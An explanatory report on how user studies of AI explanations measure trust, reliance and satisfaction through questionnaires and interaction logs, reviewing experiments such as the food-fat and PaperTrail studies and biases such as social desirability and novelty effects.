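# Self-report and behavioural logs in user studies of AI explanations

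## What user studies of AI explanations measure

In a user study of AI explanations, people work with an AI system that gives reasons for its outputs, and researchers collect evidence on what those reasons do for them. Some of this evidence is self-report, in which participants answer questions about their attitudes, experience or own behaviour. The rest is behavioural measures, which are scores that researchers compute from what participants did. These usually come from an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what each person saw, clicked, typed and decided. Many studies collect only self-reports and then draw conclusions about behaviour, so it is important to know when ratings can substitute for behavioural measures.

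### Explanation interfaces and the studies that test them

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows a user why the system gave an output. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveys 53 publications and distinguishes what to explain, which concerns the algorithm, from how to explain it, which concerns the interface. One design in the survey estimates the fat content of a meal from a photograph and lists the ingredients that the model recognised. Another shows 16 loan applicants in a spreadsheet-like table, where users can sort the columns or change an applicant's details to see whether the decision changes.

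Explanations also vary in content. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) lists the common types: the weight each input carried, similar cases from the training data, if-then rules, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the output to change. It also includes the model's confidence in its prediction, which gives no reason for the prediction but can help a user decide whether to rely on it.

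*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) describes an experiment that illustrates the parts of a user study. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Their task was to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 20 reviews, after three training examples and an attention check, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The conditions were different versions of the interface, with 80 people in each. Some people saw only the review. Others saw it with the model's prediction, with the ten words that had the most weight in the model highlighted, or with both.

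The main measures were accuracy and how often people followed the model's verdicts. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Showing them the model's verdict raised accuracy to 61.9%, and showing the verdict with the important words shaded by weight raised it to 72.5%. The model's own accuracy was 87%.

Lai and Tan used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found that slightly more than 55% were between-subjects, around 30% were within-subjects, and about 15% mixed the two. Within-subjects studies need fewer people, so they are popular when the participants have to be doctors or engineers.

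User studies of AI explanations often have small samples. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies with samples of 3 to 680 people, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Larger samples tend to be made up of people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with an average of about 309 participants, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

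### Trust, efficiency and satisfaction

Researchers often ask participants whether they trust the system, whether it made them efficient, and whether they are satisfied with it. Satisfaction here means a user's judgement that the system or its explanation met their needs. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table pairs a sample statement for each of these three qualities with something a log could record instead.

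| Quality | Sample item | Origin of the item | Possible behavioural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I trust the system's recommendation/decision" | Rong and colleagues | Reliance: how often the person follows the advice |
| Efficiency | "The explanations helped me decide faster" | Written here as an illustration | Time on task |
| Satisfaction | "I was satisfied with the explanations" | Zhang and colleagues | Voluntary use: whether the person opens the explanation when free to skip it |

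Some self-report measures match their paired log measures more closely than others. Time on task is the time a participant spends working on a task, which researchers estimate from the log under stated rules for start, end and idle periods. It measures speed, which is also what participants rate in an efficiency item of this kind. Satisfaction and voluntary use match less closely, since a person can open an explanation out of curiosity or confusion. Voluntary use also depends on the design, because participants cannot choose to open an explanation that is always on the screen. Of the 85 papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey that described their explanations in detail, 42 used static displays such as prepared text or screenshots.

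The qualities that participants rate also overlap. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) had participants decide on 15 loan applications with each AI system and then fill in a trust questionnaire covering confidence, predictability, reliability, accuracy and efficiency. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, but this score partly measures perceived efficiency. The web interface also logged every decision and every request for an explanation, which could be used for behavioural measures.

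Item wording can also make it unclear what a questionnaire measures. The trust questionnaire in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes "I am inclined to delegate decisions to this system when explanations are provided". Responses to this item are participants' predictions of their own behaviour, which are still self-report. Another item is about familiarity with similar systems, which a person could have without trusting any of them. Items also vary in scope. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes both "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and "Did you trust the AI assistance to correctly grade the injuries?" Only the second names a task, and a clinician could reasonably answer the two differently.

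### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust and reliance are the two concepts that researchers most often confuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour that follows a system's advice.

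Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a sequence they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. Trust therefore influences reliance without fully determining it, so people's trust ratings can differ from their behaviour.

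*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 position paper by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, argues that research on explainable AI (XAI) has neglected the distinction between self-reported trust and behaviour. It gives the example of two studies that both set out to measure trust. In an experiment with hotel reviews, Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, and they reported that explanations increased it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues gave 199 participants different explanation interfaces for a university admissions algorithm and measured trust with a survey scale (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019). They found that the interfaces could improve comprehension but left trust unchanged.

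In Lee and See's terms, these two results do not contradict each other, even though both are described as "trust". One concerns reliance and the other concerns an attitude, so the two numbers measure different things. This does not prove that the choice of measure produced the difference, because the studies also differed in task, interface and what participants had to do. Lai and Tan's participants made decisions with the machine's help, while Cheng and colleagues' participants tried to understand decisions that an algorithm had made. Scharowski and colleagues themselves call the pair merely illustrative.

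Lai and Tan's data give a further reason to keep the terms apart. Participants followed the verdict significantly more often when the interface highlighted random words than when it showed the verdict alone. They followed 73.4% of verdicts with random highlighting and 78.7% with genuine highlighting. The random highlights may have made the model seem more trustworthy, but people who can do no better than guess and earn a bonus for each correct answer have good reason to follow almost any adviser. The share of verdicts followed does not distinguish that motive from trust.

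Some researchers also use "trust" to describe behaviour. Rong and colleagues classify agreement with the model as "observed trust", and Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "demonstrated trust". Mehrotra and colleagues state their assumption that people who rely on a system more often also trust it more. They say that questionnaires better capture trust as a nuanced belief, since reliance can have other causes, while behaviour is easier to compare with how well the system actually performs.

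Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines, because they think an object cannot betray anyone and people can only rely on it. Even on that view, a questionnaire measures some kind of attitude, which is different from the act of relying on the machine.

Scharowski and colleagues suggest using questionnaires and also recording behaviour. Researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will, or will not, rely on a system, while those who record only behaviour may wrongly infer that people trust it.

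Neither measure alone shows whether people relied on the advice appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so any score for it must account for which advice was correct. In all five conditions where Lai and Tan showed people a verdict, people followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

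### How often researchers use each kind of measure

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 articles, from searches that ended in January 2024, and found 126 measurements of explainability. Of these, 113 fall into five categories that rest mainly on questionnaires and rating scales, including 10 measurements of satisfaction with the explanation and 4 of trust in it. The other 13, about one in ten, record what participants did with the explanation: clicks on it (5), time spent on it (4), whether people accessed it at all (3) and how they came to start it (1).

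These figures cover only measures of the explanation itself. They exclude trust in the system as a whole and time spent on the task, so they probably understate how much behaviour researchers record overall. Mehrotra and colleagues' review of work on appropriate trust up to June 2022 found a more even split between self-report and behaviour. About 40% of its papers measured trust by self-report alone, about 26% by behaviour and about 20% by both, while the other 14% had no user study. Among the papers with a user study, a little under half used self-report alone.

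Studies that record behaviour usually collect self-reports too. Raees and Papangelis reviewed only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so their sample cannot show how common such measures are. But 20 of their 22 studies also collected subjective ratings, most often of participants' confidence in their decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, adding sources to a chatbot's answers significantly affected both the time participants spent and every self-reported variable. When the answer was correct and came without an explanation, participants who had sources took longer over the task.

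Researchers still publish studies that rely wholly on self-report. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) used questionnaires made up entirely of self-report items to ask lay people about an AI system for detecting skin cancer. It then compared their answers with the system's measured performance. This comparison can show whether people's opinion of a system is too high or too low, but not whether they would act on its advice.

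Questionnaires differ from study to study. Of the 128 most cited articles in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 74 used a standardised questionnaire and 35 used their own items. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found 16 studies that used surveys, 12 of which had developed their own questionnaire. Only 17 of the 128 articles used the most popular standardised questionnaire, a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

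In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Brühlmann and their colleagues (2024) tested that scale on 1,485 people and found that its items measure two things, trust and distrust, which a single total mixes. Two studies that both report "trust" from a questionnaire may therefore have measured different things.

### An invented study of code review

Scores of both kinds are easier to follow on one fixed example. The study below is invented, and no real data stand behind it.

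Forty code reviewers, who check changes to software before they go into use, make yes/no decisions about proposed changes with the help of an AI adviser. Each reviewer decides 12 cases with version A, which gives advice without explanations, and 12 other cases with version B, which adds explanations. In each version the adviser is right on 9 cases and wrong on 3. The study software logs what happens, and after each version the reviewers rate their trust, efficiency and satisfaction.

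The design is within-subjects, and each version yields 40 × 12 = 480 decisions, 360 of them in response to correct advice and 120 to wrong advice. The adviser is equally accurate in both versions, so if a reviewer follows it more often in version B, better accuracy is not the reason.

Good reliance here means following the advice in the 9 cases where it is correct and rejecting it in the other 3. A reviewer who does this decides all 12 cases correctly, while one who always follows the advice decides only 9 correctly.

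## Do ratings of trust and preference predict what people do?

Ratings are easier to collect than logs, so anyone who designs a user study has to decide early on whether a rating can stand in for a behavioural measure. That depends on whether the rating is meant to predict differences between designs or between people, since either prediction can fail while the other holds. In the code-review example, a researcher who sees higher trust ratings for version B than for version A might conclude that reviewers also make better use of the advice in version B, which is a prediction about designs. The researcher might also expect the reviewers who gave the highest ratings to follow the most advice, which is a prediction about people.

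### The food-fat experiments

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested predictions about explanation designs. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time answered the same question, and the screen showed an explanation. For 12 plates, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI recognised, which works like a rule about which ingredients make a plate fatty. For the other 12, it showed four photographs of plates the AI treated as similar, and people had to draw their own conclusion from them. This report calls the two types "ingredient lists" and "similar plates", which are easier to remember than the paper's terms, "deductive" and "inductive"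 explanations.

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in two online experiments. In one, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial exercise that researchers use in place of the real one. They saw whether the plate really reached the stated fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the food themselves, as a user of such a system would. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations (both kinds, one after the other), 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. People rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5, and at the end they chose which of the two AIs they preferred.

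| Task | Measure | Ingredient lists | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Trust (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Predicting the AI | Share who preferred it | 38% | 62% |
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food | Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Judging the food | Share who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Judging the food | Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
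| Judging the food | Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the AI with similar plates, while people who had to judge the food trusted and preferred the AI with ingredient lists. In the second group, 68% also chose the AI with ingredient lists as more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, this group was right 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. A team that chose a design for this task by trust, preference or helpfulness would have chosen ingredient lists, with which people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

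The paper does not calculate how often people agreed with the AI overall, but its published accuracies make this possible. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. People therefore agreed with the AI about 74% of the time with ingredient lists (0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.52) and about 68% of the time with similar plates (0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.37). There is no significance test for this difference, but people seem to have agreed more with the AI that they trusted more, although their trust ratings did not predict whether that agreement was warranted.

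Higher trust ratings also went with higher accuracy in one comparison from the same experiment. People who saw explanations of either kind rated their trust in the AI higher than people who saw bare recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they were right more often (74% against 68%). Even so, they did no better than if they had always agreed with the AI, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

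The difference on the AI's mistakes comes from only three plates per person for each kind of explanation, and the stakes were low. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

Their own explanation is mental effort. People who had to predict the AI had to work through the explanations, and they rated ingredient lists as more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), so they may have preferred the easier kind. People who had to judge the food could skip the explanation and accept the answer. They may even have taken a demanding explanation as a sign of competence. This is a guess, since neither experiment measured how much attention people paid to the explanations.

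In a small follow-up that fits the guess, eleven people, mostly graduate students, came to the lab and judged the food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar plates, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the results of the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people attend to them. The sample is too small to settle this (eleven coin tosses give a split of 8 to 3 or wider about 23% of the time), and students in a lab differ from online workers in other ways.

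Many of these students said that similar plates made mistakes easier to spot, but they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates. Online, people had accepted more mistakes with ingredient lists. In both settings, people accepted more mistakes from whichever AI they trusted more. Asking people to think aloud during a study may also change the preferences that researchers are trying to record.

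### When ratings and behaviour change separately

In the food-fat experiments, trust and agreement probably moved together. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which they did not. The explanation interface it tests, also called PaperTrail, splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and points the answer left out. The study compared it with an ordinary interface that gives source citations. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used each interface once to improve a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration.

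Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 out of 7 with citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). But people kept about as much of the model's draft. On a scale where 1 means that they changed nothing, the score was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a trust-behaviour gap, but a study of this size could easily have missed a change in behaviour. When 26 people each use both interfaces, a change must be at least about 0.57 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two results for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fall in trust was 0.51 on that scale, and a change in reliance of the same size would go undetected in a large share of such studies.

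The score is also ambiguous, because someone who checks every claim and finds the draft sound gets the same value as someone who never checks. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to verify its answers. Time pressure also mattered. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half the participants mentioned the pressure. One wrote that it made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have.

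Satisfaction can be just as uninformative about the quality of decisions. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent in a simple grid game. After each round, the system offered an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. Three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side before accepting or rejecting the update. One group saw the agents on the board where participants had just given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group had to accept every update without a demonstration.

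Average satisfaction with the explanations was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. But when an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who had seen the contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who had seen the same board. The latter group did worse than guessing, probably because people tend to assume that their corrections helped.

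Some individual ratings in the study matched behaviour more closely than the satisfaction total did. Participants rated whether the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent's behaviour, and the same-board group gave higher ratings than the contrasting-board group (5.06 against 4.55). The same-board group also recognised beneficial updates more often on the board where they had given feedback (89.8% against 77.7%).

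Participants also rated the final agent's skill compared with their own. The contrasting-board group gave higher ratings than the control group (3.64 against 3.09 out of 7), and its agents scored more points (9.77 against 8.11). This group also let the agent play a final round for a bonus most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was significant. In this study, ratings matched behaviour better when the question was close to the behaviour the researchers cared about, as the skill question was and the general satisfaction question was not.

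### How often the two kinds of measure agree

Single studies can only show that ratings and behaviour sometimes disagree. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives a wider view by surveying experiments that changed something about an AI system or its explanations and measured the effect on trust. The survey uses "behavioural trust" for measures that this report counts as reliance. It lists outcomes paper by paper, and the table adds them up.

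| Effect on trust | Self-report (41 results) | Behavioural (23 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23 (56%) | 11 (48%) |
| Mixed | 10 (24%) | 4 (17%) |
| No effect | 3 (7%) | 7 (30%) |
| Negative | 3 (7%) | 1 (4%) |
| Inconclusive | 2 (5%) | 0 |

Positive results are about equally common for both kinds of measure. The clearest difference is in "no effect" results, which make up 30% of the behavioural results and 7% of the self-reports. Ratings may respond more readily to a new feature than behaviour does. But this count ignores sample size, and a noisy measure in a small study will often miss a real effect. Most of the papers used only one kind of measure, so the two columns also differ in the tasks and systems studied.

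Eleven papers measured both ratings and behaviour, which allows a fairer comparison. The results matched in five papers, of which four found a positive effect on both measures and one found no effect on either. In three papers, ratings rose but behaviour did not change. The other three had mixed results on at least one measure. None of the eleven found that ratings and behaviour moved in opposite directions.

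Three of the four papers with two positive results varied how accurate the model was. People have good reason both to think well of an accurate model and to follow it, so agreement between ratings and behaviour is perhaps easiest to find in these studies. Changing only the explanation gives people less reason to do both.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the numerical results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of r = 0.194 between explainability and trust, though this may not settle whether ratings predict behaviour. The value of r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relation. Its square, here about 4%, is the share of variation they have in common.

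This figure measures the link between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. There is no separate estimate for reliance. The studies' results also varied a good deal, and about 78% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. The meta-analysis is evidence that explanations raise trust only a little on average, but it does not estimate how far a trust rating predicts what people will do.

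### Do people who trust more also rely more?

Testing whether ratings predict what individuals do requires correlating each person's rating with that person's behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed such correlations for automation in general. They found that the average correlation across people between trust and reliance, which they call "dependence", was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes more mildly that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely.

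Some of that variety comes from which behaviour researchers measure. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people worked with an alarm system and rated their trust in it during training. Their ratings correlated at r = 0.31 with later reliance, which here meant letting an item pass when the system gave a green signal, but did not correlate with compliance, which means acting on a warning.

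In the PaperTrail study, the correlation between trust and reliance also differed between two versions of the interface: 0.57 with ordinary citations and 0.06 with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that PaperTrail's detailed evidence may have weakened the link between general trust and what people did with the text. But the study had only 26 participants, too few for precise correlations. The approximate 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, are 0.23 to 0.78 with ordinary citations and −0.34 to 0.44 with PaperTrail. They overlap, so the difference could be partly or wholly chance.

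Ratings correlate much more strongly with one another than with behaviour. Trust and rated usability correlated at 0.74 and 0.73 in the two PaperTrail conditions. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with 120 decisions per person, also found a strong correlation between them. These correlations are easy to over-interpret, because the same person gives both ratings within a few minutes, often on similar scales, and a generous or irritable mood will affect both. They do not show that either rating is related to behaviour.

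The experiment with 120 decisions did find one link between ratings and behaviour. People who rated the system as more usable tended to decide faster, with a moderate correlation. The correlation combines data from all versions of the system, so part of it may reflect differences between the versions.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which rated trust was strongly related to behaviour and others in which the two diverged. It points to similar findings outside AI, in research on inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an impulse), where questionnaires and behavioural tests also give different results. The researchers measured only behaviour in their own experiment, on the grounds that the decision matters most in many settings, as when a radiographer's diagnosis affects the patient more than the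 radiographer's opinion of the software does.

### A weak correlation does not make ratings invalid

Trust ratings could still be valid measures of trust despite these findings, because trust is not the only cause of reliance and researchers cannot measure both without error.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists three influences on reliance besides trust: the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and a person's earlier experience. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that difficulty can raise reliance while lowering trust. When a task gets harder, people may feel less able to do it and rely on the automation more, sometimes even where they would do better alone. The automation also makes more mistakes on hard cases, and people who notice them trust it less. An accurate questionnaire would then record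 falling trust while the log recorded rising reliance.

Risk may have a similar effect. As Visser and colleagues point out, someone who reports trust might act on it when little is at stake but hesitate when a mistake would have serious consequences. Reliance also takes different forms in different situations. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, it includes leaving the automation on and paying less attention to the road. A single trust rating is unlikely to predict all such behaviours equally well.

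Measurement error is the other reason for caution, and behavioural measures often have more of it. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first alone and then again with a classifier's verdicts on the screen. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The screen highlighted the words that had decided the verdict for some people, random words for others, and nothing for the rest. The behavioural score was the share of cases in which someone switched to the classifier's answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong.

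People reported less trust in the most accurate classifier with highlighting than without it, but they went along with more of its mistakes. Average rated trust was 3.0 without highlighting and 2.7 with it. People went along with the classifier's mistakes in 6% of the possible cases without highlighting and in 36% with genuine highlighting.

This evidence against ratings is weaker than it looks because the classifier made so few mistakes. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to copy a mistake, and their score is a single yes or no. With 286 valid participants in nine groups, the 36% is about 11 people and the 6% about two. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. The ratings followed the quality of the classifiers quite well, ranging from 2.7 to 3.0 for the best one, 2.2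 to 2.6 for the middle one and 1.9 to 2.0 for the worst.

Measurement reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is stable rather than random error. It tends to be low for scores based on few decisions. In the code-review study, each version contains only three wrong verdicts. A reviewer with an even chance of following each one will follow all three or none a quarter of the time, and so look gullible or vigilant by luck alone. Reliability is also low when people hardly differ from one another, because there is little stable variation for a rating to predict.

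Random error in either score weakens the correlation between them. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to what the scores measure, the size of the effect is easy to state:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavioural score)

Dividing by the square root turns this into a correction for unreliability, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904:

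corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavioural score)

Suppose that trust ratings and reliance correlate at 0.20. The trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, which is realistic for a scale with several items (Solomon and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.825 for their satisfaction scale). The reliance score is based on a handful of decisions and has a reliability of 0.40. Correcting for this unreliability gives a correlation of 0.20/√(0.85 × 0.40) = 0.20/0.583 = 0.34, which raises the shared variation from 4% to about 12%. With measures this unreliable, even a perfect relation between trust and reliance would produce an observed correlation of only 0.58.

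A correlation of 0.20 may understate the relation between trust and reliance, which could be much stronger, though still modest. The corrected figure estimates that relation without measurement error, but all real ratings contain some error. To estimate how well the actual ratings predict people's stable tendency to rely, researchers should correct for error in the behavioural score alone, which gives 0.20/√0.40 = 0.32.

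The correction also adds no information. If the correlation of 0.20 came from the 40 reviewers in the code-review study, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.48. The correction would widen it to about −0.20 to 0.83, even without allowing for uncertainty in the two reliabilities. The data would be compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. The correction can also mislead if the errors in the two measures are related. For example, a tired reviewer might give careless ratings and also accept advice without checking it, and the formula cannot distinguish that from a real link between trust and reliance.

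Unreliability also cannot explain the food-fat result. That result compares average scores for two designs, and random errors tend to cancel out in an average over many people. These errors do not systematically favour one design, but they do make a real difference harder to detect. This may partly explain why reliance did not detectably change in the PaperTrail study and why "no effect" is so common among behavioural results. For a team choosing between two explanation interfaces, the replicated food-fat experiments are therefore a better reason for caution than weak correlations across people.

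A trust questionnaire can thus measure trust well and still be a poor substitute for a behavioural log. Suppose a code reviewer using version A follows 80% of both the right and the wrong verdicts, and so decides 7.8 of the 12 cases correctly on average. With version B, the reviewer reports more trust. If the reviewer now follows 90% of all verdicts, the average rises to 8.4, because most of the verdicts are right. If the reviewer follows 90% of the wrong verdicts but still 80% of the right ones, the average falls to 7.5. The same increase in the trust rating could accompany either outcome.

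## Asking for ratings: social desirability and ways to reduce it

The code reviewer in the last example did trust version B more. In a real study, the researcher sees only the rating, and a reviewer may rate version B higher because the researcher seems proud of the explanations, or because they think a conscientious professional ought to like them. Such motives can lower ratings as well as raise them, and how much they matter depends heavily on how researchers run the study.

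### How an answer becomes distorted

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others, or oneself, would view favourably. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into two components. Impression management is deliberately shading an answer to look good to whoever may read it. For example, a code reviewer who skips the explanations may report reading them all in case a manager sees the results. Self-deceptive enhancement is a sincere but flattering view of oneself, such as that of a reviewer who skips half the explanations and still feels thorough. There is no sharp line between this and honest misjudgement.

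*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence for economists, similarly separates concern for how others see us from concern for how we see ourselves. It adds fear of material costs, such as losing a job or a benefit. This fear can affect even surveys that look anonymous. For example, many user studies recruit on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where worker IDs once turned out to reveal personal information.

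Demand characteristics are cues in a study from which participants can infer what the researcher hopes to find. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) explains that participants often share that hope and try to supply the "right" result, though some who resent the researcher try to disprove the hypothesis. Demand characteristics and social desirability can bias answers in opposite directions. If a researcher is plainly looking for people who follow bad advice, participants who want to help will say they followed it, while those who want to look competent will deny it.

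Some people also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence. It raises every score on a questionnaire where agreement always means more trust. Labels and descriptions can affect answers in a different way, by changing what people expect and therefore what they think they see, so the resulting answers may be sincere.

When a team is choosing between two explanation interfaces, bias in the ratings matters only if it differs between them. Suppose reviewers' real trust averages 3.2 out of 5 for version A and 3.4 for version B. If politeness adds 0.4 to every rating, both averages are too high, but the difference is still 0.2. If politeness adds 0.3 to version A and 0.6 to version B, because everyone can see which version the researcher cares about, the difference grows to 0.5.

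### Praise for the researcher's product

Dell and colleagues measured how much people favour a product they associate with the interviewer. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. Each man watched a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In most interviews, the interviewer said that one phone was running "my new player".

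In 200 of the interviews, both phones showed an identical video. Participants preferred the interviewer's phone to the other by 2.5 to 1 (103 to 41), and 56 saw no difference. In another 150 interviews, the interviewer's phone showed a visibly worse copy, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate.

| Interviewer's video | Participants | Interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
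|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical | Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Identical | Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Worse | Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Worse | Drivers | Local | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Worse | Students | Foreign | 10 | 38 | 2 |

In the remaining 100 interviews, participants compared the good and the bad copy, with neither linked to the interviewer. Only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the bad one.

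The preference was strongest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign interviewer spoke to the drivers through a translator. It is less certain that the interviewer's being foreign caused the stronger preference. The gap between the foreign and local interviewers was not statistically significant with identical videos (p = 0.13) and was barely significant with the worse video (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer also brought a second person to every interview with a driver, so the study cannot separate the effect of social status from that of facing two people.

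Participants also gave reasons. One student, who had watched the same video twice, said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate and less blur. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants believed their answers and were not just being polite. Asking people to explain a rating is therefore a poor test of whether it is biased, since they can give detailed and confident reasons for a difference that does not exist.

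The script called the player "my new player", so participants may have favoured it because it was the interviewer's, because it was new, or both. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) tested newness alone. Each of the 48 participants compared two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which product was labelled "new".

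The highest reported share of participants who preferred the product labelled "new" was 77%, so the typical effect was smaller. Ratings of the search engine rose by up to 7.1% under the "new" label. For the chatbots, participants rated the one they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the identical one.

People also missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. A label can therefore affect behavioural measures too, though in this study it shifted preferences more.

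Both experiments apply directly to explanation interfaces. When a study compares an AI adviser with and without explanations, participants can usually tell which version is new and which one the researchers built.

### Reluctance to admit relying on AI

Participants tend to err in the other direction when asked about their own use of AI, and underreport it. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) anonymously surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% reported using AI tools themselves, but respondents put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The University of Chicago explains that the two figures should roughly agree if everyone answers honestly and accurately, because the respondents belong to the same population as the peers they describe.

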